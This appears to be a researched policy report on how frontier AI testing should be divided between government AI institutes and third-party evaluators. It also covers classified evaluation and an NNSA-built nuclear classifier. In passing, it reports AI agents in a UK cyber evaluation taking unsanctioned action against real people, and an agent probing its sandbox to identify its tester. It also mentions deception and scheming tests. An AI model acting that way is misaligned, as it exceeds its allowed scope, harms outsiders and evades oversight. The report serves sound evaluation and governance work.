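# Dividing AI evaluation between government institutes and third-party evaluators

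## Who tests frontier AI models, and what the proposed split is

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) puts the cut-off at one year behind the state of the art. Three kinds of organisation test these models for dangers: the companies that develop them, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and non-governmental evaluators such as METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, and Apollo Research in London. There are few testers outside the companies, and they rarely get more than a few weeks with a model, so researchers have begun to ask how these testers should divide the work.

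### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a test or study of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing.

Capability evaluations test what a model can do. One common format is the "capture the flag" challenge, which appears in the UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024). Testers hide a marker, the flag, in a target computer system, give the model software tools and see whether it can get in and find the flag. Scoring is easy to automate because the model either finds the flag or doesn't.

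Tests of behaviour, also called propensity evaluations, measure what a model does when it has a choice. Testers might set a task that the model can finish most easily by lying to its supervisor, and count how often it lies. A model may be able to deceive people but seldom do it, so a capability score doesn't show how often it will.

In a safeguard test, testers try to get a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), reports that in 2025 the UK institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that would have let users get help with biological weapons, and that OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model.

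Capability and safeguards are hard to measure separately, because a model that refuses to answer a chemistry question gets the same score as one that doesn't know the answer. Testers who want to measure capability therefore have to break the safeguards or ask the developer for a version without them. They also have to bring out the model's full ability (elicitation) by trying different prompts, training the model further on similar tasks, or building software that lets it use tools and check its own work. A poor result may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. The UK institute wrote in 2024 that it had a long way to go before it could claim to come close to the most a well-motivated attacker could get out of a model.

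Every evaluation has three steps, which *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) calls developing the audit, collecting evidence and judging evidence. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen.

Developing the test starts with a risk model, an account of how the harm would come about. Someone then has to turn that account into tasks a model can attempt and write a marking scheme. If the worry is an inexperienced user, the prompts should read like an inexperienced user's.

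Running the test means giving the model the tasks and scoring its responses. The effort varies a great deal. The UK institute's 2024 plan had a light tier of automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Worrying results would trigger a second tier with more manual work. The heaviest tier would take several weeks, with experts probing the model by hand and possibly a human uplift study. In such a study, some people attempt a task with the model and others use existing tools such as internet search.

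Judging the result means deciding how much danger the score indicates. A high score on a virology test is hard to interpret until someone compares it with expert or novice scores on the same questions, and with a threshold ideally set before the test began.

Evaluations can be divided by step as well as by risk, with different organisations taking different steps. For example, a government could write a test, have a private group run it, and then judge the outcome itself. But the steps can be hard to separate. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, point out that some elicitation methods need repeated trials on one particular model, so the people who write the test need about as much access as the people who run it. Whoever judges a score may also need to know a lot about how the test was developed.

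### Who does the testing

Developers do more testing of frontier AI models than anyone else. They pay their own teams, know how they built the model, and decide whether to release it. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, says internal teams know their systems deeply and treats outside assessment as a supplement to their work. It adds that outsiders may be particularly helpful in highly specialised or classified areas. Public rules also rely mostly on developers. Of the 136 provisions in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow assessment by an independent third party, with some overlap where a rule offers a choice. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers also decide who else gets access to their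 models and in what form. This gives them considerable influence over other evaluators' results.

Government institutes, often called AI Safety Institutes (AISIs), are taxpayer-funded state bodies that evaluate frontier models. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They therefore test by agreement. The UK institute cannot impose decisions on companies or other parts of government, but it has expertise, the standing of a state body, and findings that developers and ministers may want to act on. The EU's AI Office is the main exception because it both evaluates models and enforces a law.

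The UK institute is the oldest of these bodies and the largest of those with easily found figures. The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, the month of the international AI safety summit the government hosted at Bletchley Park. The institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and "UK AISI" refers to it under both names. It has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft for access to their models before release, and it has evaluated more than 30 frontier models, according to CEPA.

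The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and, according to All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, housed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues put its funding at $10 million and its staff at around a dozen; the British institute then had around £100 million over several years and dozens of researchers. The government later restructured the US institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a change that the online reference page *AI Safety Institutes* dates to June 2025. CAISI still tests models before release, and since June 2026 the US government has also had a classified benchmarking process.

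In 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US set up an International Network of AI Safety Institutes to coordinate evaluations and test models together. The network announced a joint test of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) in July 2025, and Brundage and colleagues list every member except the US as taking part. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since founded their own institutes.

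Most private evaluators are non-profits, and most are specialists. METR is best known for testing whether models can act autonomously, Apollo Research for testing for deception and scheming, and SecureBio for testing for biological risks. Their money comes from philanthropy and from the developers themselves. They have no legal powers either, and they lack a government's standing, so a developer that dislikes an evaluator can choose not to invite it back. In July 2026 safety testing still depended on companies choosing to work with outside evaluators, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI does require companies that sign it to undergo independent external evaluation if they can find qualified assessors, but signing is voluntary.

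Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialised non-profits and government institutes together had "only a few hundred" full-time employees working on frontier AI, excluding developers' own teams. Their approximate figures, based on public information, are 21 to 50 staff at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo, over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year at UK AISI, and substantially fewer resources at CAISI. Even at the top of those ranges, METR and Apollo together have fewer staff than UK AISI has technical staff. Stein and colleagues looked at nine regimes in high-risk industries and concluded, very roughly, that the public body in one large jurisdiction, such as the US or the EU, might need hundreds of people by itself.

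From here on, "third-party evaluator" means an evaluator that is neither the developer nor a government body, so the term covers METR but not UK AISI. Others use it more broadly. UK AISI has described its own work as third-party evaluation, reasonably, since it is independent of the companies it tests, and Brundage and colleagues also count government institutes as third parties. This report uses the narrower definition because the proposed division of labour is between government institutes and other outside evaluators.

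### The proposed division of labour

Under the proposed split, government institutes would run the evaluations that require security clearances (official permission to see classified information). Third-party evaluators would cover neglected risks, which developers study less than the expected harm to society would justify.

The proposal that institutes handle tests requiring clearances has precedents. Thurnherr and colleagues see institutes as the natural developers of tests that require classified information, tight information security and a high degree of independence from AI companies. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in safety-critical evaluations, especially those that require looking inside the model, and would leave much of the rest to private evaluators under public oversight. UK AISI described a similar practice in 2024, saying it favoured areas where government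 has special expertise, such as national security, and areas where it would not duplicate others' work.

The part of the split about neglected risks fits the literature less closely. Thurnherr and colleagues would fund third parties to write tests for some risks whose harm falls mainly on outsiders, such as whether a model helps somebody towards a biological weapon using only unclassified information. Brundage and colleagues go further and want private organisations to do most auditing under public oversight, because governments struggle to hire experts and keep up with the technology. Several of them work at METR, Apollo and other organisations that would do the auditing. But Thurnherr and colleagues also argue that publicly accountable bodies should play a bigger role where companies and third parties both have the wrong incentives, and Stein and colleagues treat large potential harm to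 outsiders as a reason for public involvement. By that reasoning, a neglected risk could just as well go to a government institute. The split therefore draws on these works but doesn't quite match what any of them recommends.

Whether the proposed split is a good idea depends on three questions. One is how much testing requires a security clearance. Thurnherr and colleagues warn against overestimating this, because a large share of the work on biological risk, such as testing how well a model troubleshoots laboratory methods, can use unclassified material. If the same is true of other risks, only a small share of testing has to be reserved for the institutes.

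It is also unclear what developers neglect. Where outside evaluators get non-public access, they mostly study biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear and deception risks, and Brundage and colleagues found little outside assessment of how the companies manage risk internally. But a gap in outside testing doesn't prove that developers neglect the subject, so someone would have to check each risk separately.

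The last problem is coordination. A government institute may be unable to tell an evaluator without security clearance what it found, or even what it tested. The two could then run the same test twice, or each could leave a risk untested because it believes the other has covered it. Either mistake would be serious in a field with only a few hundred specialists.

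## Rules for deciding who should run which evaluation

Stein and colleagues worked out a rule for dividing tests between government institutes and third-party evaluators by looking at how other high-risk industries organise their audits. Thurnherr and colleagues started from what each kind of organisation is good at. Both groups would give the most secret tests to government, but they disagree about new and poorly understood risks. The proposed split leaves some of these risks to third parties.

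### How other industries divide the work

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, defence contractors and the power grid. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms. For each, they worked out which of the three steps (developing the audit, collecting the evidence, judging it) the public body takes itself. They also rated the industry low, medium or high on conditions that might explain this division of work.

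Four of these conditions make up what they call criticality:

- Risk uncertainty is how poorly people understand the danger. They estimated it from the length of the industry's technical standards and the share of standards still in draft.
- Harm to outsiders is how likely and how serious an accident is for people outside the firm. They took this from the UK government's National Risk Register, which has entries for events such as a civil nuclear accident.
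- Verification cost is how invasive a check has to be. A simulation counts as cheap and an experiment in the real setting as expensive.
- Information sensitivity is the strictest secrecy rule that applies to what the auditor has to see.

They also looked at market concentration, because a public body can keep up with a few firms more easily than with thousands. They measured it with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. For AI they assumed six developers, two with 25% of the market each and four with 12.5% each, which gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875. Anything above 1,000 counts as high. The last two of the seven conditions, public attention and the rarity of the auditors' skills, play a smaller part in the argument.

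These are the ratings, with the regimes where the public body does most at the top:

| Regime | Risk uncertainty | Harm to outsiders | Verification cost | Information sensitivity | Market concentration | Steps the public body takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear cybersecurity | medium | high | medium | high | high | all three |
| Aircraft | medium | medium | high | high | high | all three |
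| Medical software | medium | high | high | low | low | all three |
| Online platforms (EU) | medium | low | medium | medium | high | all three |
| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | low | medium | low | high | high | two of three |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | low | high | low | high | medium | develops standards only |
| Radio devices | low | low | medium | high | low | develops standards only |
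| Company accounts | low | low | medium | medium | low | develops standards only |
| Credit ratings | medium | low | low | medium | medium | develops standards only |

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies do more of the auditing where criticality and market concentration are high. This pattern fits the top and bottom of the table better than the middle. For example, power-grid cybersecurity rates high on both harm and secrecy, but the public body only develops standards.

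Secrecy is a poor guide to who audits in these nine regimes. The public body takes all three steps in two of the five regimes with highly sensitive information, and in two of the four with less sensitive information. Uncertainty is a much better guide. The public body takes all three steps in four of the five regimes rated medium and in none of the four rated low. Verification cost is also a good guide, since the public body takes all three steps in both regimes rated high and in none of the three rated low. This may be why the power grid looks odd. Its information is secret and a failure could be catastrophic, but the risks are fairly well understood and the checks are cheap.

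Nine cases are too few to give these counts much weight, and some of the ratings are shaky. The appendix rates radio devices high on sensitivity, but the reason given is about aircraft electronics, and the main text describes the information in radio audits as less sensitive. Defence contractors are rated high on market concentration, but the index value listed is 176, well within the paper's own range for low. The measure of uncertainty is also debatable, because thousands of pages of standards could mean that engineers understand a risk very well. Still, the proposed split assigns work to government based on secrecy, and the best-known comparison with other industries offers little support for making secrecy the main criterion.

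### The three-step rule and what it gives for AI

Stein and colleagues turned the comparison into three questions, which a government would ask about each type of audit.

The government first considers how critical the evaluation is. If the risk is severe or uncertain, the information is sensitive, or the checks are expensive, the auditor must be independent of the company, which means either a public body or a private auditor that a public body appoints. The company may choose and pay its own auditor only if the risk is well understood and the test procedure is standard.

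The next criterion is efficiency, meaning who has the staff, skills and access to run the evaluation, or could get them soonest. The number of tests needed matters a lot here. For example, no agency could test every model of radio, so private laboratories do it.

The last step is to match each evaluation to an evaluator. Public bodies are independent and can get security clearances, but they hire slowly and may lack niche skills. Private auditors appointed by the government bring specialists, though the tendering process is slow. Auditors chosen by the company are flexible but have a reason to be lenient, because they want to be hired again. The company's own staff know the product best and are the least independent.

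Applied to AI, this gives the public body a direct role in tests that concern critical risks such as national security, require a look inside the model, and involve sensitive information. Stein and colleagues imagine mixed teams of officials, appointed experts and senior people from the developer. They would leave most governance and security audits and simple benchmark tests to private auditors.

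None of the nine industries in the sample rates high on risk uncertainty, but AI does, so the claim that very uncertain risks need public auditors goes beyond the sample. AI's other ratings are unsettled. Its rating for harm to outsiders could be low or high, depending on how the technology develops. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), AI's average over all seven conditions lies between 1.7 and 2.86. Credit ratings average 1.5 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, so AI could belong almost anywhere in the table. The recommendation for direct public testing depends on policymakers agreeing that AI's true average is near the top of its range.

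A bigger limitation is that the comparison describes who audits but doesn't measure whether the audits work. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this and assume, following the economist Claude Ménard, that oversight works when the type of auditor suits the conditions of the industry. But the existing arrangements also come from political history, and some have failed badly. The comparison includes credit ratings as an example of private auditing, although the rating agencies' mistakes helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. A government that copied the pattern would get the arrangements other industries have, whether or not they work.

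### Who should write the tests

Thurnherr and colleagues, whose memo dates from January 2025, asked the narrower question of who should develop an evaluation.

An evaluation can be developed in four ways. A government institute can write the test alone, which keeps information secure and the test independent of the developer, but this costs a lot and builds no expertise outside government. The institute can also write the test with contractors, which brings in specialists but takes some coordination. Public bodies, foundations or AI companies can fund third parties to work independently. Those third parties can try experimental approaches and replicate each other's results, but government has less control over quality. The AI company can also write its own test. It has the skills and can do the work cheaply, but it has an obvious interest in making the test easy.

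To choose between these, Thurnherr and colleagues promise nine criteria in their abstract and number eight in the text. Four concern the risk:

- the subject expertise that the test needs
- whether it needs classified information
- how urgent it is
- whether the people writing it have good reason to prevent the harm

The other four concern the method:

- how much access to the model it needs
- what it costs
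- the technical skills involved
- how easily somebody else can verify that the finished test works

A government would apply the criteria in two rounds. It would first ask who has the skills, information, access and money to write the test. Among those organisations, it would then ask which could produce a working test fastest and which are independent enough, given the stakes. A capable organisation with the wrong incentives may still get the job, provided a public body would soon notice a defective test.

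That last condition depends on documentation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) says that policymakers can scrutinise a third party's results only as far as the third party has documented how it built and ran the test. A government that funds outside work without asking for these records gives up its main way to check the quality of that work.

Thurnherr and colleagues work through three examples.

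The most dangerous evaluation tests whether a model could give detailed instructions for advanced biological weapons. The testers would attack the model with nearly full access to its internals. They might need classified information, and government weapons experts could supply subject knowledge without putting secrets at risk. The recommendation is that institutes and other public bodies develop the test in-house.

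A human uplift study is the suggested way to test whether a model helps people towards a biological weapon using only unclassified knowledge. It requires biologists, but no secret information and little special access. The recommendation is to fund several third parties, and possibly also to require AI companies to develop their own tests that outsiders can verify.

The last example is cyber misuse, tested from outside by trying to get harmful help from the model. Expertise exists both inside and outside government, and most of the information is unclassified, so the conclusion is the same as for the uplift study. The example predates the US government's classified benchmarking process by more than a year, and a government that keeps its cyber tests secret would have to reach a different conclusion.

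The weapons-instructions test goes to government mostly because it requires classified information and deep access to the model. The size of the harm can't explain the division, since the harm is large in all three examples. The two examples about biological weapons even concern the same risk, yet they go to different evaluators.

The criteria have no weights, and the memo states that they aren't a detailed algorithm, so another group could use the same list and reach different verdicts. It may also matter that the signatories include people from UK AISI, Apollo Research and SecureBio, who know the work well but have a stake in who gets it, because they work for the kinds of organisation that would receive these tasks.

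### Who should take on a risk that nobody understands yet

The two groups disagree most clearly about uncertainty. Stein and colleagues treat high uncertainty as a reason to bring in a public body. In their examples, Thurnherr and colleagues assign the test with medium uncertainty to government and the two with high uncertainty to funded third parties.

When a risk is new, there is no agreed test for it, so an outsider can't easily tell a careful evaluation from a lenient one. A company that chose its own evaluator could then get the result it wanted without anyone noticing. This is a reason to use independent evaluators, and Stein and colleagues think public bodies are the most likely to be independent. They add that regulators in aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and medical products learned by seeing a lot of evidence over time, which allowed them to write more standardized guidelines and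 eventually let private auditors do more.

But the lack of an agreed test is also a reason to let several groups try different ones. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that agencies tend to be careful with taxpayers' money and slow to build skills in new fields. A small organisation can spend six months on an idea that may fail. Apollo Research's tests for scheming, where a model secretly works towards goals its developers didn't intend, came from this kind of private work.

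The kind of assessment people need also changes as they learn more. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) sorts assessments by how specific they are. Once particular consequences are clear, evaluators can use a mix of methods to investigate a specific harm. Scoring a system against a defined standard is especially good at prompting action, such as a required fix or a decision to keep a product off the market. Without a defined standard for a risk, neither government institutes nor third-party evaluators can do this kind of scoring.

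A fourth, hypothetical case shows how much the results of the two rules can differ. Suppose a government wants to know whether long-term use of AI companions (chatbots that people talk to as friends or partners) makes users dependent on them. The ratings below are guesses meant to illustrate how the rules work.

A good study might take several hundred volunteers, assign half of them at random to use a companion every day, and follow everyone for six months or more. The researchers would record hours of use, contact with friends and family, and how people cope when they lose access.

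On Stein and colleagues' scales, uncertainty would be high because there is no standard measure of dependence on a chatbot. Verification cost would also be high because the study has to follow people in ordinary life. Sensitivity would be medium because private conversations need protection but aren't state secrets. Harm to outsiders is hard to rate because the people most at risk are the firm's own customers. Depending on whether that harm is rated low, medium or high, the four criticality conditions average between 2.25 and 2.75, a range that includes the 2.5 average for both nuclear cybersecurity and aircraft.

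So a test of companion chatbots would call for about as much public involvement as an audit of a reactor's computer systems. That result seems too strong, and comes largely from treating uncertainty as seriously as harm. It also goes beyond what Stein and colleagues recommend for AI, since a companion study has little to do with national security and doesn't require access to the model's internals. They do recognise studies of how people interact with AI as a type of evaluation, which needs social scientists and perhaps anonymised usage data. They estimate that such an evaluation currently takes fewer than five people for a month, and could take 10 to 100 if governments saw the risk as critical. The estimates rest on replies from 11 experts, and a month is very short for studying dependence.

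The criteria from Thurnherr and colleagues lead to a different answer. Universities, third-party evaluators, institutes and the companies themselves could all design this study, which requires psychologists and time but no security clearance. The company earns more when people use the product more, so it shouldn't be the only one to study the question. A public body could check an outside study if the researchers registered their plan in advance and published their methods. The natural conclusion is to fund several third parties and require companies to share usage records, as with the unclassified biology test.

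The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Stein and colleagues count a private group appointed by the government as independent enough for critical work, and in practice such a group is close to a third party with a public grant. Both sides would allow a university to run the companion study with public money. A third party that depends on the companion company for its income is flexible but not independent. For new risks, whether the company can choose, pay and drop the evaluator therefore seems to matter more than whether the evaluator belongs to the state.

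### Producing facts and weighing them

Even a well-run companion study would not settle how much dependence is too much. Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks people too often treat this sort of judgement as part of testing. In a post on the forum LessWrong, he separates fact generation from evidence analysis. An evaluator generates a fact by measuring how often a model completes a cyberattack, and analyses evidence by using that figure, along with the company's security arrangements and monitoring records, to decide whether the overall risk is acceptable.

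The two jobs take different skills, and Shlegeris doubts that the same organisation needs to do both. Specialists who try to break into a company's network gain little from working alongside the people who write the overall assessment. He also expects that in the most dangerous period third parties should generate only a small part of the relevant facts, with the company reporting the rest. If he is right, outsiders would mostly check and interpret what companies report, so a plan that only assigns tests would leave out much of their work.

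Some work already looks like this. By his classification, METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report was evidence analysis, while the dangerous-capability tests of METR and UK AISI are fact generation. The Frontier Model Forum similarly distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which examine how a developer ran its tests and whether its conclusions follow, from robustness assessments, which apply independent methods.

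Shlegeris then asks whether a report's conclusion depends on facts that the report doesn't state. He calls this "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean it as an accusation. For example, an assessor might read confidential documents, conclude that the risk is low, and publish only the conclusion, so readers have to trust the assessor's judgement. He doesn't count it as laundering when readers only have to trust somebody to report a plain fact honestly, which requires less trust.

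The unstated facts are usually the company's secrets in a review of its safety case, but in dangerous-capability tests they are often the evaluator's, such as test questions that would lose their value if developers saw them. He puts METR's and UK AISI's tests in the second category. CAISI's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek and Apollo's early scheming tests relied on neither company secrets nor evaluator secrets.

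Confidentiality gets assessors better access, but it can make companies harder to compare. Public comparisons put more pressure on the worst performer, though they also give companies a reason to share less. METR deliberately made its Frontier Risk Report hard to use for such comparisons. An assessor who gets too little information has to choose between assuming the worst and making a best guess. AI Lab Watch, a website that graded developers, initially marked Google down on security because Google disclosed little about it, and some Google DeepMind staff found the grades less credible as a result. Assuming the worst gives companies a reason to disclose more, but it can also produce ratings that insiders know are wrong.

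### Dividing by risk, by step or by secrecy

A single risk can include both classified and unclassified work, as the two biology examples show. This is a problem for dividing evaluations by risk, such as giving biology to government and AI companions to universities, though that rule is the easiest to explain. If government took all of biology, its few cleared experts would spend time on tests that others could run, and if it took none, nobody would do the classified work.

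Dividing an evaluation by step works better for some tests. In the companion case, independent psychologists could design and run the study, the company could supply usage records, and a public body could decide what level of harm calls for action, since that decision involves values as well as data and a public body at least has to answer to voters for it. This arrangement works less well when some results are classified. A third party can't weigh a result it isn't allowed to see, and if it sees only "passed" or "failed", it has to take the most important part of its evidence on trust. Someone with access to both the classified and unclassified results would have to do the final weighing.

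The proposed split bases the government's half on secrecy. People without clearances can't write a test that needs state secrets or see all of it, and that restriction is hard to get around. The next section covers how institutes run such tests.

Sensitive information includes company secrets as well as state secrets. Company secrets call for access agreements and security controls, and a government clearance doesn't help with them. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose giving independent evaluators access like an employee's to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The assessments would start with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, those agents' permissions, and the alignment of the models, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A third party could examine these highly sensitive matters without being part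 of the state.

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that developers and evaluators both need privacy, and that current methods are especially bad at protecting the evaluator's. If a developer can see the test questions, it can train its next model on them, and the test stops measuring anything useful. This problem applies equally to tests run by institutes and by universities.

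Evaluators cannot always know beforehand whether a result will be sensitive. They may start from public information and find a way past a model's safeguards. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation ministry, recommends that evaluators document their methods, the system they tested and the uncertainty in their results, but withhold details that could enable misuse, compromise safety or spoil the test. Third parties would therefore need a way to pass dangerous findings to government, even if all their planned work was unclassified.

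The proposed split also uses a different criterion for each side. Government gets the tests that require clearances, and third parties get the risks that developers neglect. Some tests meet both criteria, and many meet neither. The study of whether a model helps novices with unclassified biology needs no clearance, and developers already pay attention to the subject, so read literally, the split assigns it to neither side. A risk that is both neglected and classified would go to both sides, although only government could do the work.

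A workable rule would assign individual tests rather than whole risks. Government would do any work that requires state secrets, which may be only choosing the questions or interpreting the results. The remaining tests would go to either an institute or a third party, depending on who has the skills and can stay independent of the developer. Whether developers neglect a risk would help decide which tests to fund first, but would matter little to who should run them.

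## What government evaluators can do with clearances and classified information

An evaluation can be classified in one part and open in the rest. The classified part may be the intelligence behind the questions, the answer key, the place where the test runs, the model itself, or the result. Each case limits an evaluator without clearances in a different way, sometimes only slightly.

### Where secrecy enters an evaluation

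Evaluators base their test questions on a risk model. In 2024 the UK AI Security Institute wrote that detailed risk models often require highly sensitive information about particular paths to harm and the people who might follow them. If an intelligence agency knows which step defeated a group that tried to make a nerve agent, a cleared evaluator can test whether a model helps with that step. An uncleared evaluator has to guess the step from published cases, and may spend weeks testing steps that attackers already manage without help. Nobody outside government could see that the resulting score measured the wrong thing.

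Testing directly whether a model can help cause mass harm would be dangerous, so evaluators use a safer task that needs similar skills and ask experts whether it is a fair substitute. Some of those experts may have relevant classified information that they can discuss only with people who hold clearances.

For most subjects, any competent specialist can mark a model's answers. Nuclear weapons are harder because the correct answer may be a state secret. A physicist without a clearance can say whether an answer sounds plausible, but perhaps not whether the device it describes would work. A test marked this way could overrate a model that gives plausible but wrong answers.

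Where a test runs matters mainly because the testers' prompts may contain classified information. If such a prompt goes over an ordinary connection, the developer's logs may keep a copy. A classified test therefore has to run on government-approved systems, which uncleared evaluators can't use. Uncleared evaluators can still copy much of the government's other security, such as the UK institute's practices of giving staff access on a need-to-know basis and using code names for each company and each test before release.

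Government security doesn't guarantee that a model stays inside the test environment, though. In April 2026, UK AISI described an AI agent that worked out the institute's name from inside a sandbox (a closed-off computer environment). Later that year, the institute disclosed that agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. It has since changed its security arrangements, and said in October that some of that work was unfinished.

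Developers usually keep their models secret for commercial reasons. Evaluators want a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, because refusals lower the score. For example, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study of novices using models on computer-based biology tasks, gave a model zero whenever it refused a virology task. A developer can give access to a version without these refusals to anyone it trusts, whether or not they have a clearance. It may trust a government more easily, since the Frontier Model Forum wants strong security guarantees from any outsider who receives a model with fewer protections than the public version.

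A government can also classify the result of an evaluation that was unclassified until then. An evaluator without clearance might then vouch for a model without knowing that the government has found good reason to worry about it.

### CAISI's agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

In the United States, CAISI gets access to models through agreements with five developers. It announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The other two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*, CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

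The agreements cover joint research and testing before and after a model's release. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Developers frequently give it models with reduced or removed safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. NIST doesn't say how many of the evaluations took place in such environments, so it's unclear how many needed a clearance.

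CAISI belongs to a civilian standards agency, and much of the government's knowledge of weapons and attackers sits elsewhere. It borrows that knowledge through a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members from November 2024:

- the Defense Department, with its electronic spying arm, the National Security Agency
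- the Energy Department, with ten national laboratories
- Homeland Security, with its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. Its subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Members develop tests together, assess risks, and carry out red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and try to make a model behave harmfully. People from these agencies may also take part in CAISI's own evaluations.

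CAISI can work with a weapons laboratory in a way that a non-profit would struggle to arrange. The laboratory can supply the questions and judge the answers, while CAISI supplies the model and the people who know how to elicit its full ability, so neither has to learn the other's field first.

Microsoft's agreement with CAISI, as the company describes it, covers more than weapons. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, says in Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* that the company and CAISI will test Microsoft's models, assess their safeguards, and help reduce risks to national security and large-scale public safety. Much of that work could be done on unclassified systems, so a government agreement with a developer doesn't necessarily involve classified evaluation.

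### The nuclear classifier

A filter for conversations about nuclear weapons shows more clearly what classified knowledge can add. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the filter's announcement on 21 August 2025. By then, the two organisations had worked together for more than a year, including on how to deploy Anthropic's model, Claude, safely in top-secret environments.

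Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes how NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of indicators that separate a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that let them share it with Anthropic's team. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email.

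NNSA could not share classified information with Anthropic, and Anthropic could not share its users' conversations with NNSA. Anthropic therefore used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose staff checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two repeated the process.

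In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones, and 96.2% of its labels were correct overall. All of its errors were therefore missed weapons queries. These misses made up 5.2% of the weapons queries and 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts (3.8 ÷ 5.2) were weapons queries.

Most real conversations are harmless, so false alarms matter more in use than they did in the test. If the test had 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. Getting all 80 right is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.7%. At that rate, the classifier would wrongly flag about 3,700 of every 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics.

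The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a share of real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. Another tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic concludes that the classifier works well in practice but gives no detection rate for real traffic. Such a rate would be hard to calculate, because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

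The test also can't establish whether NNSA's list of indicators would detect a competent weapons programme. Anthropic built the classifier from those indicators and tested it on prompts modelled on NNSA's examples, so a high score shows that the classifier learned what NNSA wanted it to learn. Only people with clearances can check whether the indicators themselves are adequate.

Still, the division of labour was efficient, because only red-teaming and writing the list needed people who knew the classified information. People without that knowledge could build the classifier, generate prompts and fix false alarms. Classifying the whole project would have shut out the engineers who did most of the building.

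### How the institutes' mandates narrowed

Governments moved their institutes closer to this kind of work in 2025, when the British and American institutes both dropped "safety" from their names. By May 2026, CAISI's agreements with developers followed the directives of US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements' stated purposes include helping the government understand the state of international AI competition, which is very different from testing whether a model is safe to release.

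The American institute had nearly disappeared. In Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute*, written in early 2025, the policy writer Dean Ball describes a memo from the first day of the Trump administration suggesting that agencies consider firing recent hires, who made up virtually all of the institute's staff. The firings didn't happen, but Ball used the episode to argue for keeping the institute and raising its budget.

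Ball thought the Biden administration had stretched "AI safety" to include algorithmic bias and misinformation, which made the subject divisive. He wrote that the institute's staff mostly worried about catastrophic harm. If he was right, the new mandate was close to what they were already doing. TRAINS supports his view, since the Biden administration set it up to cover nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks.

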